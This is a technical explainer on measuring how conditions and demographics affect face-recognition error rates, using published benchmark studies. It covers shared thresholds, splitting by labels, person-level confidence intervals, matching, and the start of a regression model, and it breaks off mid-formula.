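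For each of three algorithms, the researchers set one threshold that accepted 10% of all impostor pairs. They calculated the FMR separately for 22 pairs of environments, such as hallway with canopy. The FMR ranged from 1% to 43% for an algorithm from the University of Ljubljana, from 3% to 27% for one from the Stevens Institute of Technology, and from 4% to 24% for one from the Chinese Academy of Sciences. These ranges are a poor guide to current matchers because the algorithms are old and the 10% setting, which the researchers chose to make better use of limited data, is far looser than any border system would use.

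Phillips and colleagues could compare the two errors in 16 pairs of environments filmed in different weeks. Where the algorithms accepted more genuine pairs, they generally accepted more impostors too. Larger faces also had both a higher verification rate and a higher false match rate (FMR). Ranking the environments by verification rate alone would therefore make some look easy only because their scores were higher for genuine and impostor pairs alike.

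To check whether impostor scores differed between environments only in mean and spread, the team rescaled them to the same mean and standard deviation in each. This is close to giving each environment its own threshold. For the Ljubljana algorithm, the standard deviation of the 16 FMRs fell from 5.1 percentage points to 0.3, and for the Stevens algorithm from 5.0 to 0.4. For the Chinese algorithm it rose from 3.4 to 4.7, because some environments produced more extreme impostor scores than their mean and standard deviation would suggest. Calculations that assume normal distributions, like the one above, can therefore put a real threshold in the wrong place.

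Impostor pairs filmed in the same week had an average FMR of 22%, compared with 9% for pairs filmed in different weeks. (The NIST report's text labels both numbers "cross-week", but its graph shows that the 22% is for same-week pairs.) A benchmark with many impostor pairs from the same session will therefore have a higher FMR.

The reason is less clear. The team filmed at only one location each week, so two people filmed in the same week also shared the location and usually the camera and the task. Only the canopy was used in two different weeks, and both the camera and the task changed in between, so the data are not enough to separate these influences. "Environment" also combines several factors. On the lawn, people always blew bubbles and were filmed with the same camera, so a high FMR there might come from the sunlight, the camera or the way people hold their heads when blowing bubbles.

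### Reporting both errors

NIST's demographic tests offer a good model for presenting the results. In an annex to *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3* (2019), NIST plots FNMR against FMR for each group and marks the same threshold on every curve. A mark further along the FMR axis means more false matches for that group, and a mark higher on the FNMR axis means more false rejections. NIST's newer online tables of false matches and false rejections do not describe one system at one setting, because they use different photographs and different thresholds. NIST sets the threshold at an overall FMR of 0.003% for the table of false matches and 0.001% for the table of false rejections.

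An analyst can report the effect of a condition as follows:

1. Choose the FMR that the application requires, and state which impostor pairs it refers to, including whether they come from the same session.
2. Set one threshold on a development set of other people, with the conditions mixed roughly as they will be in use. Take it from the actual impostor scores, and publish its value and the mixture.
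3. Apply it unchanged to the test set. For each condition, give the FNMR and the FMR side by side, with the number of pairs and of people behind each.
4. If a condition has no false matches, give an upper limit instead of zero. For N independent pairs the limit is about 3/N at 95% confidence, or 0.1% for 3,000 pairs. It is higher if the pairs reuse the same images.
5. In a separate column, give the FNMR that each condition would have with its own threshold at the same FMR, also set on the development set. Label it as a measure of how well the matcher separates people, unless the system will really switch thresholds.

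## Splitting benchmark results by labelled condition

The simplest way to look for causes in a mixed benchmark is to sort its pairs by a condition that somebody has labelled and compare the error rates:

1. Label the condition in every image, then work out a label for each pair from its two images.
2. Put pairs with the same label into one group.
3. Calculate the FNMR and the FMR of each group.
4. Split each group again by a second label, and check whether the original difference is still there.

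Lu and colleagues worked this way with 20.3 million pairs from IJB-B and 47.4 million from IJB-C.

### From labelled images to labelled pairs

*IARPA Janus Benchmark-B Face Dataset* (Whitelam, Taborsky and colleagues, 2017) describes a test protocol designed for such comparisons. It uses single images or video frames rather than merged templates, because a template that combined images of a man with and without a moustache would have no single value for facial hair. Online workers labelled most of the factors by hand, analysts checked the labels, and software estimated yaw. IJB-C has a similar test, and NIST's *IARPA Janus Benchmark C* (2017) gives its purpose as "failure analysis".

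A pair is outdoor if both photographs were taken outdoors, indoor if both were taken indoors, and mixed otherwise. Sex and skin tone have no mixed group because FNMR is computed from genuine pairs, and the protocol has no genuine pairs whose two images differ in these labels. For yaw and roll, Lu and colleagues grouped pairs by the difference in angle between the two images.

They tested five neural networks, two of which shared an architecture but had different training sets, and also averaged the five scores. At an FMR of 0.01%, the averaged score had an FNMR of 29% on IJB-B and 24% on IJB-C. These rates are a poor guide to current matchers because the networks are old and the images difficult, but the tests produced plenty of failures to divide into groups.

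### Results for one factor at a time

| Factor | Easier to verify | Harder to verify |
|---|---|---|
| Yaw difference | Under 30° | Over 30° |
| Roll difference | Under 30° | Over 30° |
| Setting | Both images indoors | One or both outdoors |
| Nose and mouth | Visible in both images | Hidden in one or both |
| Forehead | Visible in both images | Hidden in one or both |
| Sex | Men | Women |
| Age | 35 to 49 | Under 20, and to a lesser extent over 50 |

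Pose and occlusion were associated with the largest drops in accuracy, while facial hair made little difference. Lu and colleagues report these results as one ROC curve per group, so the curves compare the groups at separate thresholds and show which group did better more clearly than how much better it did.

The team suggests that outdoor photographs are harder because they are often overexposed, or blurred by a handheld camera moving as the photographer walks. The protocol lacks the labels needed to test this, or to test whether make-up explains the lower accuracy for women.

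### Separating a mismatch in pose from an extreme pose

When yaw differs greatly between two images, at least one face is far from frontal, so errors on such pairs could come from the mismatch or from the extreme pose itself. To separate these causes, Lu and colleagues split pairs whose yaw differed by less than 15 degrees by their average yaw. Accuracy changed little up to 30 degrees and then dropped sharply. It was about as low for pairs with an average yaw above 45 degrees as for pairs whose yaw differed by more than 45 degrees.

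Two similar side views are therefore still hard to compare. Lu and colleagues conclude that a face turned this far hides too much information, whatever the pose in the other image. However, their networks averaged the embedding of each face with that of its mirror image. The researchers also ignored whether a face was turned left or right, so their "similar" pairs may include left profiles matched with right profiles, which show different sides of the face. A fairer test of similar views would distinguish between the two directions.

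Video frames, which make up 55,026 of the 66,780 images with faces in IJB-B, could also exaggerate the effect of a yaw difference. Two frames from one video share a camera and a day, usually the lighting, and often the pose. If the test includes such pairs, images with similar yaw will seem easier to match partly because some of them come from the same video.

### Why an effect of roll points to alignment

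Lu and colleagues attributed the effect of roll to failed alignment rather than to the matcher. That is plausible, but people with strongly tilted heads may also be dancing, lying down or playing sport, and their photographs may be more blurred. IJB-B includes hand-marked positions for the eyes and nose, so an analyst could check by aligning the same pairs with these marks and recalculating the errors. If the effect of roll disappeared, alignment was the cause; otherwise, the likelier explanation would be some other condition that accompanies tilted heads.

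### When a second label changes the answer

Lu and colleagues also split the IJB-B results by sex and age together. Accuracy peaked at ages 35 to 49 for men but kept rising with age for women. Men's advantage disappeared at ages 50 to 64, and women were easier to verify from 65. The overall finding that men are easier to recognize therefore depends on how many younger people the benchmark contains.

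This looks like an interaction between sex and age, but the photographs may also differ in ways that the age and sex labels don't record. For example, the older women in IJB-B were prominent enough to appear in freely licensed videos, and perhaps more of them were politicians filmed from the front at a lectern.

The results were less orderly when split by sex and skin tone, and Lu and colleagues saw no clear trend. On the protocol's scale from 1 (lightest) to 6 (darkest), recognition worked better for women in groups 4 and 6, better for men in groups 1, 2 and 5, and equally well for both in group 3. Chance tends to produce irregular patterns like this when there are few people in each combination of sex and skin tone.

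Even the results for skin tone alone differed between the two benchmarks. In IJB-B, accuracy generally fell as skin became darker, except that the darkest group did better than groups 2 to 5. In IJB-C, group 1 still had the highest accuracy and group 5 the lowest, but the other four were almost equal. IJB-C extends IJB-B by about 1,700 people, so changing the sample was enough to change the order. Because the benchmarks overlap, agreement between them is only partly independent confirmation.

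Two further splits involved the setting. Accuracy was good only for indoor images in which the nose, mouth or forehead was visible. Accuracy was also higher for smaller yaw differences, both indoors and outdoors, and higher for indoor pairs at every yaw difference. Lu and colleagues call the effects of setting and yaw independent. Their curves show that neither factor reverses the effect of the other, but they don't show that a given yaw difference lowers accuracy by the same number of percentage points in both settings.

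### Why neckties seem to help

When results are split by one label, all the other conditions can still vary within each group. *A Comprehensive Study on Face Recognition Biases Beyond Demographics* (Terhörst, Kolf and colleagues, 2021) splits results by 47 attributes, including hats, hair colour and eyebrow shape. The study used 3.3 million photographs of more than 9,000 people and two networks, FaceNet and ArcFace, which shared an architecture and training images but had different training objectives.

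Some of the results are easy to believe, such as the higher error rates with hats and glasses. At an FMR of 0.1%, ArcFace rejected 12.3% of genuine pairs with hats and 6.5% without, and 9.1% with glasses and 6.5% without. But neckties seemed to reduce errors by a larger factor than hats increased them. FaceNet rejected 19.7% of genuine pairs with ties and 41.0% without, and ArcFace rejected 3.8% with ties and 8.5% without.

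Most of a tie is outside the part of the image that the network receives. Terhörst and colleagues suspected that people wearing ties are often at public events, where photographers take well-lit frontal pictures. But they found this explanation hard to defend because the result had passed their validity check.

That check tests whether unequal group sizes could explain a gap in error rates. For each attribute, they drew six random groups of photographs as large as the group with the attribute, and six as large as the group without it. If the error rates of the large and small random groups differed by less than 10%, they called the result valid. (The formula printed in the paper gives the relative difference, so the intended validity score is one minus its absolute value.) For ties and FaceNet, the random groups had FNMRs of 31.7% and 32.5%, so unequal group sizes do not explain the gap.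 But random groups have roughly the same mix of poses and lighting whatever their size, so the check cannot show whether people wearing ties were photographed in better conditions.

The 10% limit can also discard useful evidence. ArcFace rejected 16.7% of genuine pairs of Asian people and 6.8% of other pairs. Terhörst and colleagues judged this result not valid because random groups of the same sizes had FNMRs of 6.0% and 7.2%. But the smaller random groups had the lower error rate, so group size should have made Asian faces look easier to recognize. A better test would compare the real gap with the random one in both size and direction.

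The threshold may explain part of the gap. If the team set it within each group, as their description suggests, each impostor pair in the Asian group consisted of two people of the same ethnicity. Such people are harder to tell apart, so the threshold has to be stricter, which raises the FNMR.

Many of the 47 attributes also overlap. Lipstick, earrings and heavy make-up tend to occur together, and all three are more common among women. "No beard" covers nearly all women as well as clean-shaven men, so its higher error rate may reflect a difference between the sexes. Terhörst and colleagues published a table of correlations to help readers spot such cases, but readers cannot use it to check for overlap with lighting or pose, which were not labelled.

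An attribute's effect can also depend on the network. FaceNet did worse on wavy hair (an FNMR of 41.0% against 34.2%), while ArcFace did better on it (6.3% against 7.9%).

### Errors in the labels

Random labelling errors usually make the difference between two conditions look smaller. Suppose the true FNMR is 5% indoors and 15% outdoors, with equal numbers of pairs, and annotators mislabel 10% of each group. The measured rates will be 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 15 = 6% indoors and 0.9 × 15 + 0.1 × 5 = 14% outdoors, which shrinks the gap from ten percentage points to eight.

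Labelling errors that depend on image quality are more dangerous because they can create a false difference between groups, for instance if pose software tends to put blurred frontal faces in the high-yaw group.

Missing labels can also distort the comparison. The labels used by Terhörst and colleagues came from software that transferred them from other datasets, and three people checked a sample. *MAAD-Face* (2020), which describes the method, reports 123.9 million labels. Labelling all 47 attributes in 3.3 million images would have produced about 155 million, so roughly a fifth are missing. The software relied on estimates of its own reliability, so the missing labels probably belong to doubtful cases, such as blurred or partly hidden faces. Leaving these cases out removes difficult images from both groups.

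Identity labels need checking as well. NIST lists dozens of corrections to IJB-C, including ten video frames wrongly labelled as Tony Blair, and Queen Máxima of the Netherlands entered as two different people. A wrong name can make an impostor pair look genuine in the benchmark, so a matcher that correctly rejects it is counted as making a false non-match. When one person has two entries, correct matches between them are counted as false matches. Labelling errors make up a larger share of recorded failures as matchers improve. If 0.3% of genuine pairs have a wrong identity and the matcher's true FNMR is 0.3%, about half of the recorded failures are labelling errors.

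### Millions of pairs, but far fewer people

Every extra split leaves fewer people in each cell, and a large number of pairs can hide this. If 5% of the 1,845 people in IJB-B were over 65 and 30% of those were women, the reversal between the sexes would be based on about 28 women. Lu and colleagues report neither cell counts nor confidence intervals.

The pairs are also distributed very unevenly across people. The IJB-B protocol has 68,195 single-image templates, or about 37 per person. If everyone had 37, there would be only 1.2 million possible genuine pairs. The protocol has 3.9 million, so a large share must come from people with far more images than average. A person with 100 images has 4,950 possible genuine pairs, compared with 45 for a person with ten.

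Pairs from the same person are not independent, because a face that is hard to recognize in one pair is often hard to recognize in others. Suppose a cell has 20 people with 100 genuine pairs each, and the matcher rejects 100 of these 2,000 pairs, an FNMR of 5%. Treating the pairs as independent gives a 95% confidence interval of about 4% to 6%. But if two people account for all the failures, with 50 each, replacing one of the other 18 with a third such person would raise the FNMR to 7.5%, which is outside that interval.

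Resampling whole people, a form of the *bootstrap*, takes this into account:

1. Draw 20 people at random from the 20, allowing repeats, so that some appear several times and others not at all.
2. Take all the genuine pairs of each person drawn, counting them twice if the person appears twice, and calculate the FNMR.
3. Repeat this a few thousand times. The middle 95% of the results form the interval.

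Here the interval runs from 0% to 12.5%. To compare two conditions, an analyst should draw the people once per round, calculate both error rates from that draw and record the difference, because the same people may appear in both conditions.

The lower limit of 0% is clearly wrong, since the matcher did reject some pairs. It arises because about 12% of the draws contain neither of the two difficult people. Fogliato, Patil and Perona (2023), in *Confidence Intervals for Error Rates in 1:1 Matching Tasks*, found that bootstrap intervals are often too narrow when errors are rare. They recommend the Wilson interval, a standard formula for proportions, using an effective number of pairs in place of the real one:

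N* = p(1 − p) / V.

Here p is the FNMR and V is its variance. When everyone has the same number of pairs, V is the average squared difference between each person's FNMR and p, divided by the number of people. In the example, V = 0.0225 / 20 = 0.001125, so N* = 0.0475 / 0.001125 ≈ 42. The 2,000 pairs give about as much information about the FNMR as 42 independent pairs would, and the Wilson interval runs from 1.4% to 16%.

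The confidence interval for the FMR needs more care because each impostor pair involves two people. A common bootstrap method draws people at random and keeps every comparison that involves them. Fogliato and colleagues showed that this makes the interval too narrow, because it resamples only one side of each pair. The bootstrap should keep only comparisons in which both people were drawn.

A suspiciously narrow interval can mean that the analyst resampled comparisons instead of people. *Longitudinal Evaluation of Child Face Recognition and the Impact of Underlying Age* (2024) gives a bootstrap interval of 60.2% to 66.1% for the verification rate in a group of only 20 children. If the study had resampled children, their individual rates would have to be unusually similar to produce that interval, with a standard deviation of about seven percentage points. A reader should check whether the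 study resampled children or comparisons.

*Whose Face Is It Anyway?* (Hallmen, Kampa and André, 2026) tested five models that classify facial expressions, rather than identify people, on photographs of children. Each child appeared in several photographs, so the team resampled children instead of images. The models were right for 46% of faces with an open mouth and 69% with a closed mouth, a gap very unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.0002, with 146 children). Because the two groups contained different mixes of emotions, the team also compared accuracy within each emotion and averaged the results. The gap was still 10 to 21 percentage points, depending on the model.

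Hallmen and colleagues had much less evidence about ethnicity. Accuracy was 53% for South Asian children and 61% for White children, but the first figure came from only ten children. Although the difference was statistically significant (p = 0.02), they called it exploratory.

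## Matching or balancing the groups being compared

If photos of people in neckties tend to have better lighting and poses, that advantage will affect a comparison of error rates between people with and without ties. An analyst with labels for lighting and pose can remove it by making the groups alike in both before comparing them.

### Three ways to equalize the mix

In the invented indoor and outdoor example, group A had a higher error rate than group B both indoors (3% against 2%) and outdoors (15% against 12%), but a lower overall error rate because a larger share of its pairs came from indoors.

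*Standardization*, or reweighting, keeps every pair and changes how much each setting counts. The analyst chooses a common mix and averages each group's rates with the same weights:

standardized FNMR = (indoor share × indoor FNMR) + (outdoor share × outdoor FNMR).

Weighting the two settings equally gives 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 15 = 9% for A and 7% for B, which reverses the raw ranking.

*Exact matching* gives each pair in one group a partner with the same label in the other group, and drops pairs without a partner. Group B has only 3,000 indoor pairs and group A has only 1,000 outdoor pairs, so 4,000 pairs remain in each group, three-quarters of them indoors.

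To build a *balanced subset*, the analyst chooses the mix of conditions in advance and draws pairs to match it. A half-and-half subset can hold at most 2,000 pairs per group, because group A has only 1,000 outdoor pairs.

| Method | Indoor share | Pairs used per group | FNMR, A | FNMR, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% for A, 30% for B | 10,000 | 4.2% | 9.0% |
| Standardization | 50% | 10,000 | 9.0% | 7.0% |
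| Exact matching | 75% | 4,000 | 6.0% | 4.5% |
| Balanced subset | 50% | 2,000 | 9.0% | 7.0% |

The groups' error rates differ by one percentage point indoors and three outdoors, so the size of the overall gap depends on the mix of indoor and outdoor pairs. An adjusted error rate therefore means little unless the analyst states the mix. For a site where 80% of pairs are indoors, the adjusted rates would be 5.4% for A and 4.0% for B.

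Standardization keeps every pair but loses precision, because A's 1,000 outdoor pairs carry half the total weight. A's 10,000 pairs are equivalent to about 3,600 equally weighted ones by the usual rule (the square of the sum of the weights, divided by the sum of their squares). If A had no outdoor pairs, none of the three methods would work.

Head angle and hair coverage vary continuously, so exact matches are rare and the analyst has to set a tolerance, called a *caliper*. A yaw caliper of five degrees would allow a face turned 20 degrees to match one turned 24 degrees. A tighter caliper makes the groups more alike but leaves fewer pairs.

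### Equal numbers of people do not balance a test

Many test sets sold as "balanced" contain the same number of people and photographs from each demographic group. Wu and Bowyer (2023), in *What Should Be Balanced in a "Balanced" Face Recognition Dataset?*, tested whether those numbers matter. From VGGFace2, a large collection of web photographs, they drew 200 people with 15 images each, then 100 people with 20, then 50 people with 25, for each of eight groups defined by sex and ethnicity. The genuine and impostor scores barely changed. This makes sense, since adding people makes an error rate more precise without pushing it up or down. (In 1:N searches, a larger database does offer more chances of a false match.)

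The image conditions do matter, but Wu and Bowyer found that three of these sets were not balanced for them. Average face brightness ranged from below 10 to above 220 on a scale of 0 to 255, and head pose was uncontrolled. One of the three was BFW, the 800-person set that Robinson and colleagues used to test separate thresholds.

The group with the most errors can differ between two data sets, even when both have equal numbers from each group. *Demographic bias and likelihood-ratio calibration in forensic face comparison* (Geradts, 2026) tested six open-source matchers on two balanced sets, Balanced Faces in the Wild (BFW) and Racial Faces in the Wild (RFW). The false match rate for Black people was 0.72 times the average on BFW but 1.63 times the average on RFW, the highest of any group in that set.

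Wu and Bowyer built an alternative called BA-test by filtering VGGFace2. They kept images with pitch, yaw and roll within 20 degrees of frontal, medium brightness and acceptable scores from two quality measures, and they removed photographs that seemed to carry the wrong name. This left 177,227 images of 8,321 people. They then set a threshold on white men in each dataset and calculated the FMR of the other groups. The paper's text and table disagree about the white men's FMR, so the ratios to it are safer to use:

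| FMR as a multiple of white men's | BFW | Random VGGFace2 sample | BA-test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asian women | 53 | 27 | 16 |
| Black women | 36 | 31 | 30 |
| Indian women | 33 | 27 | 25 |
| White women | 8.0 | 2.6 | 2.4 |

BA-test has smaller gaps than BFW, but the random sample is the better comparison because it has the same number of people and images as BA-test and differs only in being unfiltered. Filtering helped substantially for Asian women but hardly at all for Black women. Limiting images to a range also balances the groups less well than matching images does, since one group may still have most of its faces at 5 degrees and another at 18.

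### Hairstyle and the gap between women and men

Matchers usually make more false matches and more false non-matches on women than on men. Researchers at the University of Notre Dame and the Florida Institute of Technology have spent several years looking for the reason, mostly using MORPH, a large collection of frontal mugshots with controlled lighting.

In *Analysis of Gender Inequality In Face Recognition Accuracy*, Albiero, Krishnapriya and colleagues (2020) began with *restriction*, which means keeping only images with one level of a factor. They kept images in which hair or a hat covered less than 10% of the forehead. They measured accuracy by *d-prime*, the distance between the average genuine and impostor scores in units of their typical standard deviation. Among Caucasian people in MORPH, d-prime rose from 9.64 to 9.94 for men and from 8.27 to 8.60 for women, so the gap between men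 and women hardly changed. Restricting the images to neutral expressions or level heads did not close it either.

The forehead turned out to be too small a region to judge hair by. In *Gendered Differences in Face Recognition Accuracy* (Albiero, Zhang and colleagues, 2021), the team equalized the whole visible face:

1. Software labelled every pixel as face or something else.
2. In all images, the team blacked out the area that showed face in fewer than 10% of women's images.
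3. For each woman's image, they chose the man's image whose face region overlapped most with hers. They measured overlap by *intersection over union* (IoU), the area that two regions share divided by the area they cover together.
4. In two of the three image sets, they then equalized the share of images with make-up.

| Image set | Images per sex, visible face matched | Images per sex, make-up balanced too |
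|---|---|---|
| MORPH, Caucasian | 4,730 | 2,702 |
| MORPH, African-American | 12,383 | – |
| Asian celebrities, from the web | 16,573 | 7,820 |

The team shows the error rates only as curves. On the mugshots, women's higher FNMR disappeared after the third step, and balancing make-up gave Caucasian women a lower FNMR than men. On the celebrity photographs, the gap narrowed at each step but remained. Women's FMR on the mugshots stayed higher throughout. The team attributed this to face shape, suggesting that women's faces differ less from one another than men's do.

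But the men in that comparison still had their beards, which the software treated as part of the face. *The Gender Gap in Face Recognition Accuracy Is a Hairy Problem* (Bhatta, Albiero and colleagues, 2023) found facial hair in 70% of the images of Caucasian men and 90% of the images of African-American men in MORPH. An impostor pair with one bearded and one clean-shaven man gets a lower similarity score than a pair of two bearded or two clean-shaven men. Differences in facial hair therefore reduce false matches between men, regardless of the shape of their faces.

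Bhatta and colleagues therefore dropped all images of people who were bald or had facial hair. For each remaining woman's image, they found the man's image with the most similar hair region and kept both if the IoU of the two regions was above 0.8. They tested ArcFace and a second network trained on equal numbers of women and men, and added a set of indoor portraits from Notre Dame. Their d-prime measures the distance between women's and men's scores, so here zero means no gap.

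| Image set (images kept per sex) | Matcher | Impostor gap, before and after | Genuine gap, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| MORPH, Caucasian (684) | ArcFace | 0.246, 0.185 | 0.208, 0.004 |
| | Gender-balanced | 0.287, 0.113 | 0.260, 0.028 |
| MORPH, African-American (2,127) | ArcFace | 0.509, 0.129 | 0.283, 0.003 |
| | Gender-balanced | 0.410, 0.085 | 0.375, 0.042 |
| Notre Dame, Caucasian (344) | ArcFace | 0.224, 0.061 | 0.228, 0.000 |
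| | Gender-balanced | 0.204, 0.023 | 0.261, 0.091 |

Every gap shrank, most of them to nearly zero. Bhatta and colleagues do not report error rates before and after, but assuming normally distributed scores gives a rough estimate. At a threshold that accepts one male impostor pair in 10,000, an impostor gap of 0.509 would make women's FMR 6.6 times men's, and a gap of 0.129 would make it 1.6 times men's. For Caucasian people and ArcFace, the ratio would fall only from 2.6 to 2.1.

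Balancing also discards data, so the team drew 1,000 random subsets the same size as the balanced one to check whether chance could explain the changes. For ArcFace on images of African-American people, the random subsets had an average impostor gap of 0.503, with a standard deviation of 0.019. The balanced subset's gap was 0.129, about 20 standard deviations lower, so chance does not explain the change.

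The results for genuine pairs are much weaker. For Caucasian people in MORPH, the random subsets had an average genuine gap of 0.402 with a standard deviation of 0.252, so the balanced subset's gap of 0.004 is only 1.6 standard deviations lower. Bhatta and colleagues matched images individually, so two photographs of the same woman were usually matched with photographs of two different men. The 684 images of men show 522 different men, which leaves 162 genuine pairs if no man appears more than twice. The team marks some of the genuine results as unreliable for this reason.

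The finding also does not fully hold for web photographs. Wu and Bowyer matched women and men in BA-test on visible face area, with an IoU above 0.9. With ArcFace, the genuine gap fell from 0.53 to 0.27 for Asian people and from 0.41 to 0.28 for white people, but stayed at about 0.5 for Indian people. When they also removed men with facial hair, the gap rose to 0.88 for Indian people and to 0.68 for Black people (initially 0.31). BA-test has only 244 Indian and 577 Black men before any matching, so a few unusual people may have driven these increases. Hair seems to explain much of the gap in false matches among African-American people in mugshots, but how much it explains elsewhere is still an open question.

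### Total and direct effects

One objection to balancing hairstyles is that it removes the problem from the test without fixing it. Women usually arrive at a border gate with women's hairstyles, and the gate has to recognize them as they are. If the gate turns a woman away, it doesn't help her that the gap in error rates between women and men disappears in a hairstyle-balanced test.

The objection is right that a balanced test leaves out the part of sex's effect that comes through hairstyle. Social convention makes long hair more common among women, and long hair causes errors by covering part of the face. Hairstyle is therefore a *mediator*, a factor through which another factor has its effect. The *total effect* of sex is the difference in error rates between women and men as they normally appear. The *direct effect* is the difference that would remain if hair covered their faces equally.

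Suppose that, for both men and women, a matcher rejects 1% of genuine pairs when the face is clear and 5% when hair covers part of it. If hair covers part of the face in 10% of men's pairs and 50% of women's, the false non-match rate (FNMR) is 1.4% for men and 3.0% for women. The total effect of sex on FNMR is 1.6 percentage points, and the direct effect is zero.

Someone who wants to know whether the gate serves women as well as men needs the total effect, which balancing the groups by hair would hide. A developer looking for a remedy also needs the direct effect. If the direct effect is zero, the remedy must deal with hair, for instance by asking people to pull it back, which Bhatta and colleagues suggest for controlled settings, or by training the network to cope with it. Training on equal numbers of women and men did not remove the gap in their tests. In their 2021 study, Albiero and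 colleagues write that some people will call the technology sexist whatever the cause, while others will blame social conventions and biology. A report on the system should include both effects.

An analyst cannot tell from labels alone whether a factor is a mediator. In the indoor and outdoor example, group B may have more outdoor pairs because of how a researcher happened to collect the photographs. Setting is then a confounder, and the analyst should equalize it. But if an agency puts its outdoor cameras where group B lives, setting is part of how the system treats B, and equalizing it leaves a real disadvantage out of the total effect.

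Balancing the mediator is also not enough to estimate a direct effect, because doing so could unbalance other factors that affect recognition. For example, men whose hair covers as much of the face as a typical woman's may be younger than other men, so balancing hair could unbalance age, which Bhatta and colleagues did not match. The choice of mediator matters too, because "visible face", the factor in the 2021 study, depends on the size and shape of the head as well as hairstyle. Equalizing it therefore removes some biological differences along with the social ones.

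### Matching on brightness and quality

Wu and colleagues found that African-American and Caucasian faces differ greatly in brightness even in controlled mugshots. Pangelinan, Bezold and colleagues (2025), in *Lights, Camera, Matching*, examined whether brightness explains why Caucasian women in MORPH have lower genuine scores than African-American women. They measured the median brightness of the facial skin in each image and calculated the difference within each genuine pair. They then matched each Caucasian pair with an African-American pair that had the same difference and kept the pairs with the smallest differences.

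| Matched pairs kept per group | Average brightness difference | Change in d-prime between the groups |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 5.0 | −24% |
| 5,000 | 2.4 | −30% |
| 1,000 | 0.5 | −47% |

The two groups have the same brightness differences in every row, but each successive row restricts both groups to more evenly lit pairs. This restriction, rather than closer matching, is why the gap shrinks by 47% instead of 24%. The further reduction suggests that uneven lighting hurts Caucasian women's scores more, which is an interaction between lighting and group.

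This method also ignores how bright the images are. Two overexposed photographs of one woman can be matched with two dark photographs of another, because neither pair differs in brightness. In a stricter version, Pangelinan and colleagues removed poorly lit images and compared the full spread of brightness across the skin in all four images. The gap fell by 33% with 4,000 pairs per group, and by 31% with the 1,000 closest matches. About two-thirds of the gap therefore has some other cause, or reflects aspects of lighting that this comparison doesn't measure, such as the direction of the light.

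Matching groups on a single quality score, instead of on many separate conditions, can mislead because the score itself may depend on the group. Babnik and Štruc (2022), in *Assessing Bias in Face Image Quality Assessment*, found that quality methods designed for faces strongly favoured white people, and traced much of this to the recognition networks behind them. General-purpose image quality measures were less biased. If a face-specific method gives a Black person's photograph a lower score than an equally good photograph of a white person, matching on equal scores would pair better photographs of Black people with worse ones of white people. The recognition system would then seem fairer than it is.

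Measures of separate properties are safer. In *Demographic Variability in Face Image Quality Measures*, Kabbani, Raja and colleagues (2025) found that only two of the measures in ISO/IEC 29794-5, the international standard for face image quality, varied considerably with skin tone. Differences in image quality are also unlikely to explain every gap between groups. In Geradts's tests, mostly on synthetic faces, adjusting for quality, sex, age and visible attributes in a regression reduced the effect of ancestry on impostor scores only from 0.42 to 0.35 standard deviations.

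### What matching costs

Bhatta and colleagues kept 6% of the Caucasian women's images in MORPH and 2% of the men's. Such losses are typical when two groups overlap little, and they leave few errors to count. At an FNMR of 0.3%, the 162 genuine pairs in the earlier calculation would probably contain no failures. This is one reason such studies compare average scores instead of error rates.

The people who remain after matching may also be unusual. In *Matched sample selection with GANs for mitigating attribute confounding*, Singh, Balakrishnan and Perona (2021) worked with 30,000 celebrity photographs. They used an image generator to turn each photograph into a list of numbers that captures its appearance, so that they could match on pose, age, skin colour and background without labelling those properties. One of their methods was *propensity score* matching, in which a model estimates how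 likely an image is to belong to one group, given its other properties, and the analyst matches images with similar estimates. Their model distinguished women from men with 97% accuracy, so close matches were scarce, and the 1,210 images they kept probably over-represent people whose appearance is less typical of their sex.

Singh and colleagues matched each photograph to its nearest neighbour among the opposite sex, which left 1,000 images. Differences in age, ethnicity and smiling shrank, but make-up stayed unbalanced because hardly any of the men wore it. In tests of three networks, two photographs of the same woman were further apart, on average, than two of the same man, and this gap was larger after matching than before. They concluded that confounding may have hidden part of the problem in the full collection. The imbalance in make-up could also have contributed, as could the selection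 of atypical people.

Comparing the same people under two conditions matches many factors at once. *Quantifying Training Membership Information in the Hyperspherical Embedding Geometry* (2026) attributes any difference between the two tests in the Celebrities in Frontal-Profile dataset to pose, because both use the same 500 people. The shared identities rule out sex, skin tone and face shape as explanations, but not blur or lighting, because the profile pictures are separate photographs that may come from other occasions and cameras.

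Researchers can also study a single group. Comparisons between African-American and Caucasian people mix skin tone with face shape and hairstyle, so Krishnapriya and colleagues looked only at African-American men in MORPH. According to the review *Exploring Causes of Demographic Variations In Face Recognition Accuracy* (2023), they sampled impostor pairs that scored just above a threshold with an FMR of one in 10,000, and others from the middle of the score range. Three people rated the skin tone in each image. If dark skin caused false matches, the high-scoring pairs should have had darker ratings, but the ratings were nearly the same in both samples. This is good evidence against an effect of skin tone among darker tones, but it doesn't test the difference between light and dark skin well, because almost none of the men had the two lightest ratings.

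An analyst can check for these problems by comparing the two groups after matching on every recorded factor, including those not used for matching, and by comparing the images kept with those discarded. In the Caucasian part of MORPH, genuine scores rose for both sexes after Bhatta and colleagues balanced hairstyles, so the subset was easier than the full collection. Its error rates would be too low to predict those of a system that must also recognize bald and bearded men.

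## Estimating several effects at once with regression

Matching discards most of the data and can handle only a few factors at a time. Regression uses every pair and estimates the effects of many factors together, including ones that vary continuously, such as head angle. It can also produce estimates for combinations of conditions that appear in few pairs, because the analyst assumes a formula for how the effects combine, but the estimates can be wrong if that formula is wrong.

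Researchers at Colorado State University and NIST, among them Ross Beveridge, Geof Givens and Jonathon Phillips, worked out how to estimate several effects on face recognition at once in a series of studies from 2005 onwards. The matchers they tested are long obsolete, but the method still applies. They used a *generalized linear mixed model* (GLMM), a regression for yes-or-no outcomes that allows for some people being harder to recognize than others.

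### The model, term by term

A matcher either accepts a genuine pair or rejects it. If p is the probability of acceptance at a fixed threshold, the model describes the *log-odds* of acceptance, log(p / (1 − p)), using the natural logarithm. The log-odds are 0 when p is 0.5, about 2.2 when p is 0.9, and about 4.6 when p is 0.99. Log-odds have no upper or lower limit, so adding up effects can't produce a probability above 1 or below 0.

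With two factors, pose and blur, the model is

log(p / (1 − p)) = μ + β₁ × profile + β₂ × blurred + β₁₂ × profile × blurred + u(person).

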